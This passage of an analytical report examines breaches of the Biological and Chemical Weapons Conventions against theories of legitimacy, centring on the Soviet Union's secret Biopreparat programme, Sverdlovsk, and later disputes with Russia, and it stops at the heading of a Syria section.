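# Violations of Equal-Obligation Weapons Bans: The Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions

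## What the two conventions demand, and why fair rules are expected to be obeyed

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) are the treaties in which most of the world's governments gave up disease and poison as weapons. The BWC opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975; the CWC followed in 1993 and 1997. Both are nondiscriminatory, meaning that every party accepts the same core ban and no class of states may keep the weapons. Both build on the Geneva Protocol of 1925, a one-page ban on using such weapons in war. Dorn and Scott (1995), in *The Compliance Provisions in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, identify two gaps in the Protocol: governments could still develop and stockpile the weapons, and nobody had a means of checking compliance. The BWC closed only the first gap, while the CWC closed both.

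Governments have broken both conventions. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme while it was a party to the BWC. Syria attacked its own population with chemical weapons after joining the CWC, and Russia, also a party, has poisoned individuals with nerve agents and used chemical agents against Ukrainian troops. Lawyers and diplomats commonly expect states to obey fair rules more than unfair ones. Few rules about weapons look fairer on paper than these two conventions, so the violations are a hard test of that expectation.

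### The biological ban

Parties to the BWC may not develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or retain biological weapons, as the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* (2024) summarises it. Whether the ban applies depends on purpose. Vaccine research and military defence both need dangerous organisms, so the treaty lets parties hold them in types and amounts that peaceful or protective work can justify. Biology is dual-use, meaning that the same material and equipment have peaceful and military uses. An outsider who sees a laboratory full of pathogens therefore cannot tell from that alone whether its government is in breach.

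Almost every state has joined the BWC. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), puts the number of states parties (states legally bound by the treaty) at 190 after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives 189 as of December 2025. The lower figure fits the UN disarmament office's *Lists of States Parties, Signatory States and Non-Signatory States*, which has 185 names but was compiled before Micronesia and Tuvalu joined in 2024 (United Nations, 2024) and Comoros and Kiribati in 2025. On that count, Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have neither signed nor joined, while Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified. Because Syria is not a state party to the BWC, its violations concern only the CWC.

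A party to the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating has no inspectors to call on. The United Nations (2025) sets out the available steps. Under Article V, the parties consult one another, directly or in a wider meeting. Under Article VI, a party may ask the UN Security Council to investigate an alleged breach, and all parties promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council opens. Under Article VII, the parties promise to help a state that a violation has put in danger. The convention provides no step between consultation and a complaint to the Security Council, and a government that denies everything during consultation loses very little.

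Governments are still arguing over whether to fill that gap. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (September 2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, describes a working group with compliance and verification among its seven subjects. Verification means the methods by which parties check that others keep an agreement. When the paper was published, the group had five negotiating days left to finish its report for a 2027 review conference.

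### The chemical ban

The CWC is longer, at 172 pages, and far more demanding. Under Article I, as reprinted by the Indian government in NACWC's *Provisions of the Convention Which Shall Have the Force of Law*, each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep or transfer chemical weapons, to use them, to make military preparations for using them, or to help anyone else do so. It must also destroy any chemical weapons it has. Police may use riot control agents, such as tear gas, but no party may use them as a method of warfare. By 2018 the treaty had 193 parties. Israel had signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had done neither.

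The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements the treaty. Its work starts from declarations, in which each government formally reports its weapons, materials and sites. Governments make one declaration soon after joining and update it every year. Dorn and Scott explain that the treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules and a residual group, based on how dangerous they are and how much civilian demand there is for them. Schedule 1, which has the strictest controls, includes nerve agents, and Schedule 3 includes chemicals that industry uses in large quantities.

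OPCW inspectors then visit the declared sites and report in confidence to the Director-General, who decides whether the report leaves any "uncertainties" and, if so, asks the government to clear them up, with no deadline. If the doubts remain, or if the facts point to a breach, the Director-General must inform the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states. The weakness of this system is that routine inspectors visit only declared sites, and a government that hides a stockpile will not declare it.

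Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can demand a challenge inspection at short notice, anywhere on another party's territory. In the 1980s several negotiating governments wanted inspectors to have access at any time and in any place. The United States had proposed this but backed away after considering what inspectors might see on its own soil. The compromise was "managed access", under which inspectors may have to bargain over which parts of a site they enter. Even so, Dorn and Scott observe that Iraq, if it joined, could in theory demand an inspection of the Pentagon. The Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection only by a three-quarters majority, or 31 of its 41 members.

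If the OPCW finds a breach, it can first ask the offender to correct it. It can then suspend the offender's rights under the treaty, recommend collective measures to the other parties, and in grave cases refer the matter to the United Nations. Dorn and Scott, writing before the treaty took effect, noted that its drafters never said explicitly who decides whether a breach has occurred. The OPCW's organs have room to settle that question among themselves, and the OPCW's *Executive Council* page describes the Council as the main body for resolving doubts about compliance. The treaty also offers inducements, including help for a party that suffers a chemical attack and freer trade in chemicals. Each party must also make the banned acts a crime for its own citizens.

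The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), by contrast, lets five states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other parties. The five are those that had tested a nuclear device before 1967. The Japan Times' *Containing chemical weapons* (2006) praised the CWC for avoiding this kind of "apartheid" and counted equality and nondiscrimination among its chief merits.

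### Legitimacy as a reason to obey

That praise rests on the claim that states obey rules they regard as legitimate, even when obedience puts them at a disadvantage. The best-known version of this claim comes from the international lawyer Thomas Franck. His *Legitimacy in the International System* (1988) begins with the puzzle of why nations obey international law when so little force backs it. Most nations observe most of the rules much of the time, sometimes against their short-term self-interest.

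Franck developed his explanation in *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990) and made it part of a wider account of fairness in *Fairness in International Law and Institutions* (1995). The later book divides fairness into two independent parts, distributive justice and legitimacy. Distributive justice concerns who gains and who bears the burdens. Legitimacy is the quality that leads people to believe a rule is fair because those in charge made it and apply it by "right process". Franck draws on Tom Tyler's research into why Americans obey the law, which found that people who accept an authority's right to direct them feel bound whether or not they risk punishment. He applies this finding to states, and thinks legitimacy matters more there because the international community has so few ways to compel obedience.

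In Franck's account, four features make a rule legitimate. It should be clear enough to leave little room for evasion (determinacy), carry recognised signs of authority (symbolic validation), and treat like cases alike (coherence). It should also rest on the community's accepted rules for making rules (adherence), among which he includes the equality of states.

Franck illustrates determinacy with a case from the 1980s, when Nicaragua sued the United States over the mining of its harbours. American lawyers had a reservation that would have let them remove the case from the International Court of Justice by calling it a domestic matter. They did not use it, and the United States lost. Franck argues that the word "domestic" was too clear for anyone to claim credibly that it covered another country's ports. The episode supports him less than he supposes, because the lawyers declined an embarrassing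 argument only after the mining had happened.

Coherence matters most for comparing treaties, and Franck does not equate it with uniformity. World trade rules, for example, forbid favouritism among trading partners but allow preferences for the poorest countries. He finds that exception legitimate because it follows from a principle that other rules share and serves the purpose of the trade system. Forgiving the debts only of countries whose names begin with A to M would have no such principle behind it. On this reasoning, an unequal treaty can be legitimate if a principle explains the inequality. The difficulty for the NPT is that it divides states by whether they had tested a nuclear weapon by a certain date, which looks more like an arbitrary distinction than a principled one.

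The political scientist Ian Hurd defines legitimacy more strictly. His *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999) distinguishes three reasons for obeying a rule: fear of punishment, a calculation that obeying serves one's interests, and a belief that the rule ought to be obeyed. Hurd counts only the third as legitimacy. This belief can come from the rule's content or from how the rule was made. Because the belief is the actor's own, an outside observer's opinion of whether the rule is just does not settle whether anyone holds it.

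Hurd also rejects the usual way of putting the claim, which is that legitimacy shows its power when a state obeys against its own interests. Hurd finds this incoherent because a state that has truly accepted a rule has changed its idea of what its interests are and feels no conflict. A government that has accepted the ban on germ warfare, for example, would not consider keeping a germ arsenal. This is a fair objection to loose wording, but researchers can still test the claim by looking at losses an outsider would count, such as an arsenal destroyed, a military advantage forgone, or a rival left in a stronger position.

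The two writers therefore use one word for different things. Franck's legitimacy is a quality of the rule, and Hurd's is a belief about it. It is clearer to keep the belief apart from its possible causes:

- **Legitimacy** is the belief of those bound by a rule that it was properly made and ought to be obeyed, apart from any reward or punishment.
- **Procedural fairness** is fairness in how a rule is made and applied: who takes part, who is heard, whether like cases are treated alike.
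- **Distributive fairness** is fairness in what the rule gives and costs each party.

For the claim to hold, fair terms must produce the belief, and the belief must govern conduct when compliance requires sacrifice. A violation could mean that either condition failed.

### How equal the conventions are in practice

The CWC does well on procedural fairness. Dorn and Scott report that its designers wanted the OPCW to address developing countries' objections to international bodies dominated by great powers. No member of the Executive Council has a veto or a permanent seat, and the inspectors are international civil servants. Each region usually reserves some seats for the states with the largest chemical industries, but this privilege is mild and has an obvious rationale.

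The legal scholar James Fry goes further. His *Sovereign Equality under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2010) argues that commentators dwell on what the treaty takes from sovereignty and equality and overlook how it preserves them, "arguably better than other multilateral treaties". In an earlier version, *Sovereign Equality Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2009), he hoped to persuade the seven states then outside the treaty to join. Challenge inspections show how the treaty can do both, since they intrude deeply on a state's sovereignty but every party has the same right to demand one of any other. Governments are not equally able to use that right, however, because they must name a suspicious site and few have the satellites and spies to find one.

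The serious inequality lies in the Security Council, outside both treaties. Its five permanent members are the NPT's five nuclear states, and each can block a Council decision. The BWC authorizes only the Council to investigate complaints, so a permanent member can obstruct an inquiry into its own conduct or an ally's. Under the CWC, a permanent member cannot veto an inspection, but it can veto the stronger penalties that only the Council can order.

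It can also stop attribution, which means identifying who carried out an attack, not just establishing that someone used a chemical. FDD (2021), a memo from a hawkish Washington think tank, describes the best-known case. In August 2015 the Council unanimously set up a joint UN and OPCW body to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Its reports pointed to the Syrian government, and in 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the body's renewal.

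This complicates any test of fairness. The Soviet Union and Russia had a veto, and Syria had a protector with one. If all three broke the rules, they may have done so because unequal enforcement had deprived the rules of legitimacy, as Franck's idea of coherence would suggest, or equally because they expected to get away with it. We cannot tell from the breach alone which explanation is right.

Poorer states have a different grievance, about distribution. Both conventions offer peaceful trade and cooperation to states that renounce the weapons, the BWC in Article X and the CWC in Article XI. But Zanders and French (1999), in *Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, point out that many chemicals covered by the CWC have important civilian uses and that a government could easily convert many civilian plants to weapons work. Exporting countries therefore restrict sales, and many of them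 coordinate their lists through an informal group, the Australia Group. A supplier may still refuse equipment to a developing country that has given up the weapon and opened its factories to inspectors. Exporters can cite Article I of the CWC, which forbids them to help anyone acquire chemical weapons. NTI found transfer controls still "deeply contested" in the BWC talks of August 2026, with some states pressing for access to materials and expertise and others defending their right to refuse.

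This resentment may not affect compliance much. It might weaken the commitment of states that joined partly for the trade, but it does little to explain violations by the Soviet Union, a superpower with its own laboratories and industry.

The same ban can also demand much more of some parties than of others. A state with nuclear weapons gives up little deterrence when it renounces nerve gas, but a state without them that faces a nuclear-armed enemy may think it is giving up its only deterrent. Neither convention allows for this difference. Equal terms provide a good deal of procedural fairness, but a government may still think the bargain is unfair.

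### What would count for and against the claim

The number of compliant states is nearly useless as evidence of why states comply. Dunworth (2019), in *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*, notes that the vast majority of parties to such treaties pose no security risk to them and never had the weapons. Some joined to look like responsible citizens or to keep access to trade and technology. These states give up almost nothing by obeying, so fear, self-interest or conviction would each be enough to make them comply. Hurd makes the general point that the three motives lead to the same visible act, so an observer has to look for motives. The informative cases are governments that had the weapon, or could readily have built it, and had some reason to want it.

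Several kinds of evidence would support the claim. One is a government destroying a useful arsenal when detection is unlikely and nobody is threatening it. The BWC matters here because it has no inspectors. Hurd expects low compliance in an order that rests on coercion whenever the enforcer is not watching, and under the BWC hardly anyone is watching. Internal records would be even better evidence if they showed officials treating the ban as settled and not reconsidering compliance whenever circumstances changed. Other states defending the rule even when doing so hurt their own interests would also support the claim. Records that discuss only the chances of getting caught, or cheating by a government that had no complaint about the fairness of the terms, would count against it.

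Excuses are weaker evidence. A violator that insists it has kept the rule may be showing some respect for the rule, or may simply want to avoid sanctions. Hurd lists such justifications among five possible kinds of evidence and concedes that none is conclusive.

Violations fall into two kinds, which test different parts of the claim. In the first, a government accepts the ban, closes its programme, destroys its stocks and complies for years, until a war or a threat to its survival changes its calculation. Such a case would show that legitimacy restrains governments up to some limit, and roughly where that limit lies. One would expect evidence of internal conflict, such as objections from officials, a search for legal cover and a decision taken at the top. In the second kind, the government never accepts the ban. Its programme continues through the signing or grows afterwards, and its first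 declaration is already false. This is evidence against the idea that equal terms are enough to create a sincere belief in a rule. It doesn't show how much strain such a belief can bear, because the government never held one.

The distinction is open to abuse, because a defender of legitimacy can dismiss any violation by deciding afterwards that the violator never believed in the rule. The claim then becomes impossible to refute. The evidence of belief therefore has to come from before the breach, from what a government destroyed, declared and ordered while the rule was still easy to obey. Even then, the government may be the wrong unit to examine. Hurd treats each state as a single actor and admits that this is contentious. It is more contentious than usual for secret weapons programmes, because the diplomats who negotiate a ban and the officers who run the laboratories may not believe,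 or even know, the same things.

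## The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme

In 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its opposition to a separate treaty on germ weapons and settled the text of the Biological Weapons Convention with the United States. At the end of that year its leadership secretly decided to greatly expand its germ weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the convention a few months later but continued the programme for another twenty years. This is hard to reconcile with the expectation that states will obey fair rules, because the Soviet Union had helped to write the rules it broke.

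Most of what outsiders know comes from scientists on the programme's civilian side, some of whom defected. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, reports that all documents from the time remain classified and that the officers who ran the programme have mentioned it only to deny it. Leitenberg's 2014 testimony to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, also draws on some later Communist Party papers. Zilinskas and Leitenberg wrote a 900-page history of the programme together in 2012. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, also draws on interviews with more than 100 Soviet weapons scientists and visits to 16 sites.

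### A treaty without inspectors

Negotiators had always dealt with biological and chemical weapons together until Britain, which had already given up its own biological weapons programme, proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon unexpectedly ended the American offensive biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union agreed to a separate treaty in 1971, and the two superpowers then negotiated the final text. According to Leitenberg, they removed two provisions of the British draft, a ban on research and a system of on-site verification.

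Both governments agreed to the deletion, and Leitenberg does not say which of them wanted it more, so the deletion alone does not show that the Soviet Union was preparing to cheat. But it meant that anyone in Moscow considering a secret programme in late 1971 could assume that foreign inspectors would have no right to look for it.

The Soviet Union already had a programme to expand, which it had started in 1928. Leitenberg points out that Germany was not yet an enemy then and no other country had anything similar. In 1938 the defence minister, Kliment Voroshilov, announced that his country was fully prepared to use gas and germs against an aggressor who used them first. Zilinskas writes that the Kremlin thought this a gross indiscretion, since Soviet propagandists claimed that only capitalist states had such weapons. By the late 1960s the programme was stagnating. The Soviet Union now had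 a large nuclear arsenal, and some officers saw no need for germ weapons as well.

The 1971 decision reversed that decline. Smithson describes it as a classified joint decree of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers, the Soviet cabinet. The Soviet Union signed the convention in April 1972 and ratified it in 1975, declaring that it possessed no biological weapons. Leitenberg counts the programme as illegal from 1975, when the treaty took effect, while Zilinskas says it was already violating the main provisions when the Soviet Union signed. Work did not pause at either date.

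### Biopreparat

The government created Biopreparat, nominally a civilian enterprise in the drug and microbiology industry, as a cover for the expanded programme. It took its orders from the 15th Directorate of the Soviet General Staff, a new military department for biological weapons. According to Zilinskas, the secret edict of 1971 ordered Biopreparat's creation, while Smithson dates its founding decree to 1973. Both could be right if the later decree carried out the earlier order.

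The programme's cover was convincing because much of the civilian work was real. The Soviet Union had a large industry making medicines, dietary supplements and protein by fermentation, and many Biopreparat plants sold veterinary and pharmaceutical products at home and abroad. In 1974 the government issued a decree promoting biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. Scientists could develop the same techniques openly for these purposes and secretly for weapons.

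Smithson gives the most detailed estimate of the programme's size:

| Part of the programme | People in weapons work | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | about 30,000 | just under 40 |
| Ministry of Defence | about 15,000 | about a dozen |
| Ministry of Agriculture | about 10,000 | 6 |
| Ministry of Health | no figure | about a dozen |
| Academy of Sciences | no figure | 5 |
| Smithson's total | about 65,000 | 40–50 |

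The rows do not add up to the totals. The three staff figures add up to 55,000, which leaves 10,000 for the health ministry and the Academy if the total is right. The site counts add up to more than 70, so the total of 40 to 50 presumably leaves out institutes that contributed only some research. Leitenberg also gives 40 to 50 facilities, plus an open-air test site on an island in the Aral Sea, but gives no staff total.

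Smithson's figures rely heavily on Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992. The CIA and the Pentagon thought he exaggerated how much agent the Soviet Union made, but Western visitors found enormous production capacity at some plants. The headcount is best treated as a rough order of magnitude, though even half that number would be a very large organisation.

Much of that capacity stood idle. Leitenberg identifies at least seven or eight reserve plants that could begin mass production within a year if the leadership expected a major war with the United States. The research was also more advanced than the stockpile, which in 1990 still held only older agents that scientists had not genetically modified.

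### Why the leadership wanted the weapons

Yuri Ovchinnikov did the most to persuade the Soviet leadership to back the programme. He was a biochemist who had joined the top rank of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in his mid-thirties, and one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. Soviet biology was far behind the West because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics and whose allies suppressed it for a generation. Zilinskas argues that Ovchinnikov wanted to close the gap and saw that promising military uses for the research was the quickest way to get the money.

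In 1970 or early 1971 Ovchinnikov, the programme's most effective advocate, reportedly sent the Central Committee a memorandum urging it to apply the new biology to weapons. This account comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, a later defector, who never read the memorandum but heard about it from friends in the Academy. Colleagues also said Ovchinnikov had remarked that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for medicines, "but offer one weapon and you’ll get full support", though Zilinskas allows that the line may be apocryphal. Several scientists whom he and Leitenberg interviewed said that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons and wanted influence and funds to distribute.

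Ovchinnikov had an ally in General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the military's biological programme since 1954. Genetic engineering gave Smirnov an answer to colleagues who thought the programme useless. It helped both men that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, left military questions, which he disliked, to the Ministry of Defence, and that the armed forces habitually tried to match any new American technology. These institutional interests explain how the proposal was approved, but not what the weapons were for.

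Smithson reports that Yuri Kalinin, the director of Biopreparat, said biological weapons offered a surprise advantage for a tiny fraction of what other weapons cost. Zilinskas reconstructs a fuller rationale from the General Staff's view of the military balance. The generals thought that the United States was ahead, and weapons that no adversary knew about would be hard to defend against. Such weapons might leave the Soviet Union better placed after a nuclear war and might offset China's greater numbers, a serious concern after the two countries' border fighting in 1969. A significant share of the scientists named China as the target, although none had the clearance to see war plans.

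The programme's capabilities fit only part of this rationale. Leitenberg found that the Soviet delivery systems could not reach the United States apart from Alaska, which leaves Europe and China as the likely targets. Smithson, drawing partly on Alibek, describes plans to put biological agents on long-range missiles. But the 2012 history concluded that no such missile system was completed or tested, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the book, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Deterrence can be ruled out almost entirely as a purpose, because a weapon deters only if the enemy knows about it, and the Soviet Union denied having any.

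### The belief that America was cheating

Soviet officials justified the programme to their own scientists as a defensive measure. The KGB, the security service, told them in briefings that the United States was still developing germ weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. A story circulated that the US government had closed its military laboratories for show and moved the work to universities and private companies.

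Some people probably believed this. When the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas also points to a 1970 article in a US Army journal that speculated about weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union such an article would have signalled official approval, and Soviet officers may have assumed the same was true in America.

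Senior officials are less likely to have believed the claim that the United States still had an offensive biological weapons programme. Zilinskas thinks that senior intelligence officials must have known the programme was over. He adds that military intelligence habitually exaggerated American capabilities to help the generals win funds. Leitenberg notes that Soviet intelligence never identified where the supposed American programme was located. It is plausible that the people who made the claim benefited from it and that many who heard it believed it.

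The United States itself made the claim more convincing. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. Leitenberg reports that after Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA did not learn of the operation until early 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year. The operation was running while Ovchinnikov and Smirnov were making their case.

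Whether the deception made any difference is disputed, and Leitenberg himself seems to have changed his mind. The 2012 history called it "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief, but two years later he told Congress that it had not affected the Soviet decision. He relied on interviews with former officials and senior scientists, and on Central Committee papers that never mention it. Those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so the omission is weak evidence about 1971. The interviews are better evidence, but the deception could have influenced a few generals without the people he interviewed hearing of it. It may have helped Smirnov win an argument, but the Soviet Union had already been developing such weapons for four decades, so the deception cannot explain why it wanted them.

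Outsiders do not know what the Politburo discussed in 1971, whether anyone there raised the coming treaty as an objection, or what orders would have governed the weapons' use. Only the archives could settle these questions, but they are closed, and Russia has made it a crime to disclose information about the programme. Much of the account of Smirnov's lobbying is informed inference, which Zilinskas marks with words such as "probably" and "likely". The 2012 history lists the programme's motive and targets among its unresolved questions.

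### How the programme stayed hidden

Smithson describes four levels of access that kept many staff from knowing the programme's purpose. New recruits usually knew only their research topic, such as how a certain microbe causes disease. At the second level, staff learned of a weapons programme but were told that it was purely a defence against American aggression. Scientists at the third level learned that the work was offensive, and those at the fourth received details of particular weapons. At Vector, a large virus institute in Siberia, about 30 of 4,200 employees were cleared for offensive work.

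Many staff guessed the truth anyway. They noticed the guards around nearby buildings and the odd instruction not to talk to colleagues next door. One scientist vomited on learning what the work was for. Many had moral objections but thought resigning would bring terrible consequences, and they had no free press or independent court to turn to. They were well paid and lived in closed cities that did not appear on maps, under constant KGB surveillance.

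According to Zilinskas, biological weapons work was classified even more highly than nuclear weapons work because biological weapons were about to become illegal and nuclear weapons were not. The leaders therefore understood what they were signing. They also kept the convention's terms from the public. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported that the convention had entered into force but did not print Article I, which contains the ban, or Article II, which requires parties to destroy their weapons. Scientists at the military institutes knew about the treaty, while those at Biopreparat later said that nobody had told them.

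### Sverdlovsk

The first serious breach in this secrecy came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military compound in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, after staff failed to replace a ventilation filter. It killed dozens of people downwind. Smithson recounts that ten days after the leak, a district epidemiologist told local doctors that contaminated meat was to blame.

The authorities acted both to protect the public and to maintain that story. They moved patients to a military hospital, kept mourners away from funerals, ordered vaccinations, and bulldozed or repaved much of the compound. But doctors had seen symptoms that eating infected meat did not explain, and by March 1980 the US Defense Intelligence Agency had accounts from four Soviet informants, including a physician who had spoken to others treating the victims.

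The Carter and Reagan administrations protested several times. The Soviet government replied that the accusations were harming the convention and détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers. Soviet officials were still defending the meat story in Geneva and in the United States in the late 1980s. Outsiders could not disprove it until 1992, when the American biologist Matthew Meselson led a team to the city. The team's study, published in 1994, traced the deaths to the military compound.

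For 13 years, the other parties had strong grounds for suspicion and no way to resolve it. The Soviet Union repeated its denial whenever they asked, and it could veto a Security Council investigation. Inspectors sent soon after the outbreak could have checked the official story against the hospital records and the pattern of deaths.

### Defection, protest and denial

Western governments learned the scale of the programme from Pasechnik, who ran one of its main research institutes, in Leningrad. He defected to Britain in 1989, in late October according to Leitenberg or in March according to Zilinskas. In the spring of 1990 the American and British governments jointly asked Moscow to shut the programme down. They and their ambassadors raised it as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. They did so in private, partly because they did not want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev, the reforming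 Soviet leader, whom they relied on for much else.

Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed. Leitenberg says that Politburo papers prove beyond doubt that he knew about it. Smithson reports that in 1987 he approved a five-year plan for new agents and factories at a cost of a billion dollars. Military officials routinely lied to him, and by 1990 he faced food shortages, the break-up of the Soviet alliance and a growing challenge from Boris Yeltsin. Leitenberg suggests this weakness as one reason Gorbachev did not give up biological weapons when he gave up so many others.

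Some officials knew they were defending a lie. When Alibek brought the Foreign Ministry a draft reply to the Anglo-American protest, the deputy minister Viktor Karpov told him that nothing in the draft was true. Foreign Ministry officials had clashed with the Ministry of Defence over the issue in January 1990 and then backed down.

The Politburo had discussed the programme as early as November 1986, under the code name "Special Problems". It considered destroying the stockpile while keeping everything else, and destruction apparently began only in late 1989. The negotiation of the Chemical Weapons Convention prompted the discussion, because it raised the prospect of foreign inspectors at Soviet sites. The biological ban had not troubled the leadership for more than a decade, but possible inspections under the chemical treaty gave it a reason to start clearing away evidence.

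### Yeltsin's admission and the Trilateral visits

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and in 1992 Russian president Yeltsin publicly admitted that it had run an offensive programme in violation of the convention. Leitenberg says that the United States forced the admission. Yeltsin promised to abolish the programme and dismiss the officials responsible, but those officials kept their jobs. More defectors reported that the work was continuing, and in September 1992 the United States and Britain pressed Russia into a new agreement, the Trilateral Statement, in which Russia promised access to the Ministry of Defence's biological facilities.

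Western teams made some visits between 1992 and 1994 that confirmed their suspicions, but they did not get into the military institutes. The three governments had agreed that visits should be reciprocal, so Russians could also inspect sites in the West. This was procedurally fair, but it gave the government that had broken the treaty a respectable reason for delay. Its negotiators insisted on settling definitions and rules for visits before any military site could open, and they asked for access to American military medical laboratories overseas. The talks ended in 1996 without Western access to the Russian military sites.

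American and European aid achieved more at the civilian sites. It paid to convert Biopreparat and agricultural laboratories, which gave foreigners access to them, and Leitenberg regards the laboratories' later work as legitimate. The three main military institutes remained closed to foreigners. After Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia withdrew Yeltsin's admission and again claimed that Soviet research had been purely defensive.

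### Whether the ban ever bound the decision-makers

Soviet leaders approved the expansion before they signed the convention, and when they joined it they declared that they had no biological weapons. Because there was no period of compliance, it is very unlikely that they first accepted the ban and then abandoned it under pressure. The available evidence suggests that they never considered themselves bound by it.

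Zilinskas's list of the factors behind the decision supports this. The factors are an existing programme, a civilian industry that could hide a new one, ambitious biologists, officers eager for new technology, the military balance, and a good chance of keeping the secret. The treaty matters in this list only as something to evade. Minutes recording a real argument about the convention would count against this view, but nothing now available suggests that such an argument took place.

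There is also little sign that the Soviet Union considered the ban unfair. It negotiated the final text, accepted the same ban as its main rival and could veto any investigation, so it had less reason than almost any other party to complain about procedural fairness. The case is therefore strong evidence that equal terms, even ones a government helped draft, are not enough to make that government believe in a rule.

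Soviet actions give reason to doubt that the country's leaders sincerely believed the Americans were cheating. If they did, a defender of legitimacy could seriously argue that nobody feels bound by a rule that a rival ignores. But the Soviet programme was far older than the treaty, and the government had been inventing charges of American germ warfare since 1949. It also helped remove on-site verification from the draft treaty, although it would have had good reason to want inspectors if it truly feared American violations.

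The ban did affect Soviet behaviour. The leadership had to give up any deterrent value the weapons might have had, hide them from most of its own officials and lie to other governments for years. A government accepts such burdens when it fears exposure. In Hurd's terms, they suggest that the leadership acted out of fear and self-interest rather than a belief that the ban was legitimate.

Scientists lower in the hierarchy who found the work repugnant showed something closer to conviction. Those at Biopreparat say they did not know about the treaty, so they were probably reacting to the weapons themselves and not to the law. They had no power over policy, and the Soviet Union lost control of its secret only when a few of them left the country.

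Nixon renounced biological weapons more than two years before the convention opened for signature, after his government concluded that they had little military use. The convention's equal terms explain his choice no better than they explain Brezhnev's, because both governments had decided what they wanted from biological weapons before they signed, and signing did not change either decision.

### The convention since the Soviet collapse

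The Soviet case persuaded many governments that the convention needed verification. Experts studied possible methods from 1991 to 1994, and negotiators then spent six years on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft and stopped supporting the negotiations. It argued that the measures would not catch a determined cheat and would expose its defence research and its companies' secrets. The objection was partly about how fairly the burden would be shared, because a country with a large biotechnology industry has more to lose from visits than one with almost none.

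Because biology is dual-use, many governments doubt that verification can work. But Smithson points out that UN inspectors with broad powers uncovered Iraq's hidden biological programme in the 1990s. The difficulty is partly political, since governments rarely grant such powers voluntarily.

In 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia used the convention's procedures to make its own accusation. It alleged that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were doing military biological work. A consultative meeting under Article V ended without agreement. Russia then made the first complaint ever under Article VI, asking the Security Council to investigate. Only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

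Russia continues to press its claims about Ukrainian biolabs. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports the Russian Defence Ministry's argument that American intelligence papers released in June 2026 prove them. The ministry cited a map of Ukrainian laboratories that had studied dangerous pathogens, including plague and anthrax. Such a map would not show a violation, because whether the work is banned depends on its purpose, and the convention has no inspectors who could establish that purpose.

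For years the US State Department said in its annual compliance reports only that Russia might not have ended the Soviet programme. Since 2021 it has concluded that Russia has an offensive programme in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. Russia denies this, and the published reports contain too little evidence for other governments to judge for themselves.

The means of resolving such doubts have changed little. In October 2026, an employee of a Russian plague research institute died and officials gave conflicting accounts, according to the Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia's anti-plague laboratory* (2026). *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague* (Knox, 2026) reported that the department had sent Moscow a formal request for information. A death at a plague laboratory is not evidence of weapons work, but as with Sverdlovsk,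 foreign governments had to ask the government concerned for an explanation.

In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust, but he gave few details. Giordano (2025), in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, calls the use of AI for this purpose promising but warns that cheats could adapt the same algorithms to defeat the monitoring. Software can search trade records, publications and satellite images for suspicious patterns, but it cannot supply information from inside an institute closed to outsiders.

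The Geneva working group on strengthening the convention made its clearest progress in August 2026 on a less contentious subject, a mechanism to review advances in science and technology. NTI reports that delegates narrowed their differences over how often the mechanism should report. The group's last scheduled session began on 7 December, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to agree on a report that week. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*, delegates were still discussing "a path towards strengthening compliance and verification", 25 years after the protocol failed.

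## Syria's chemical attacks and its false declaration

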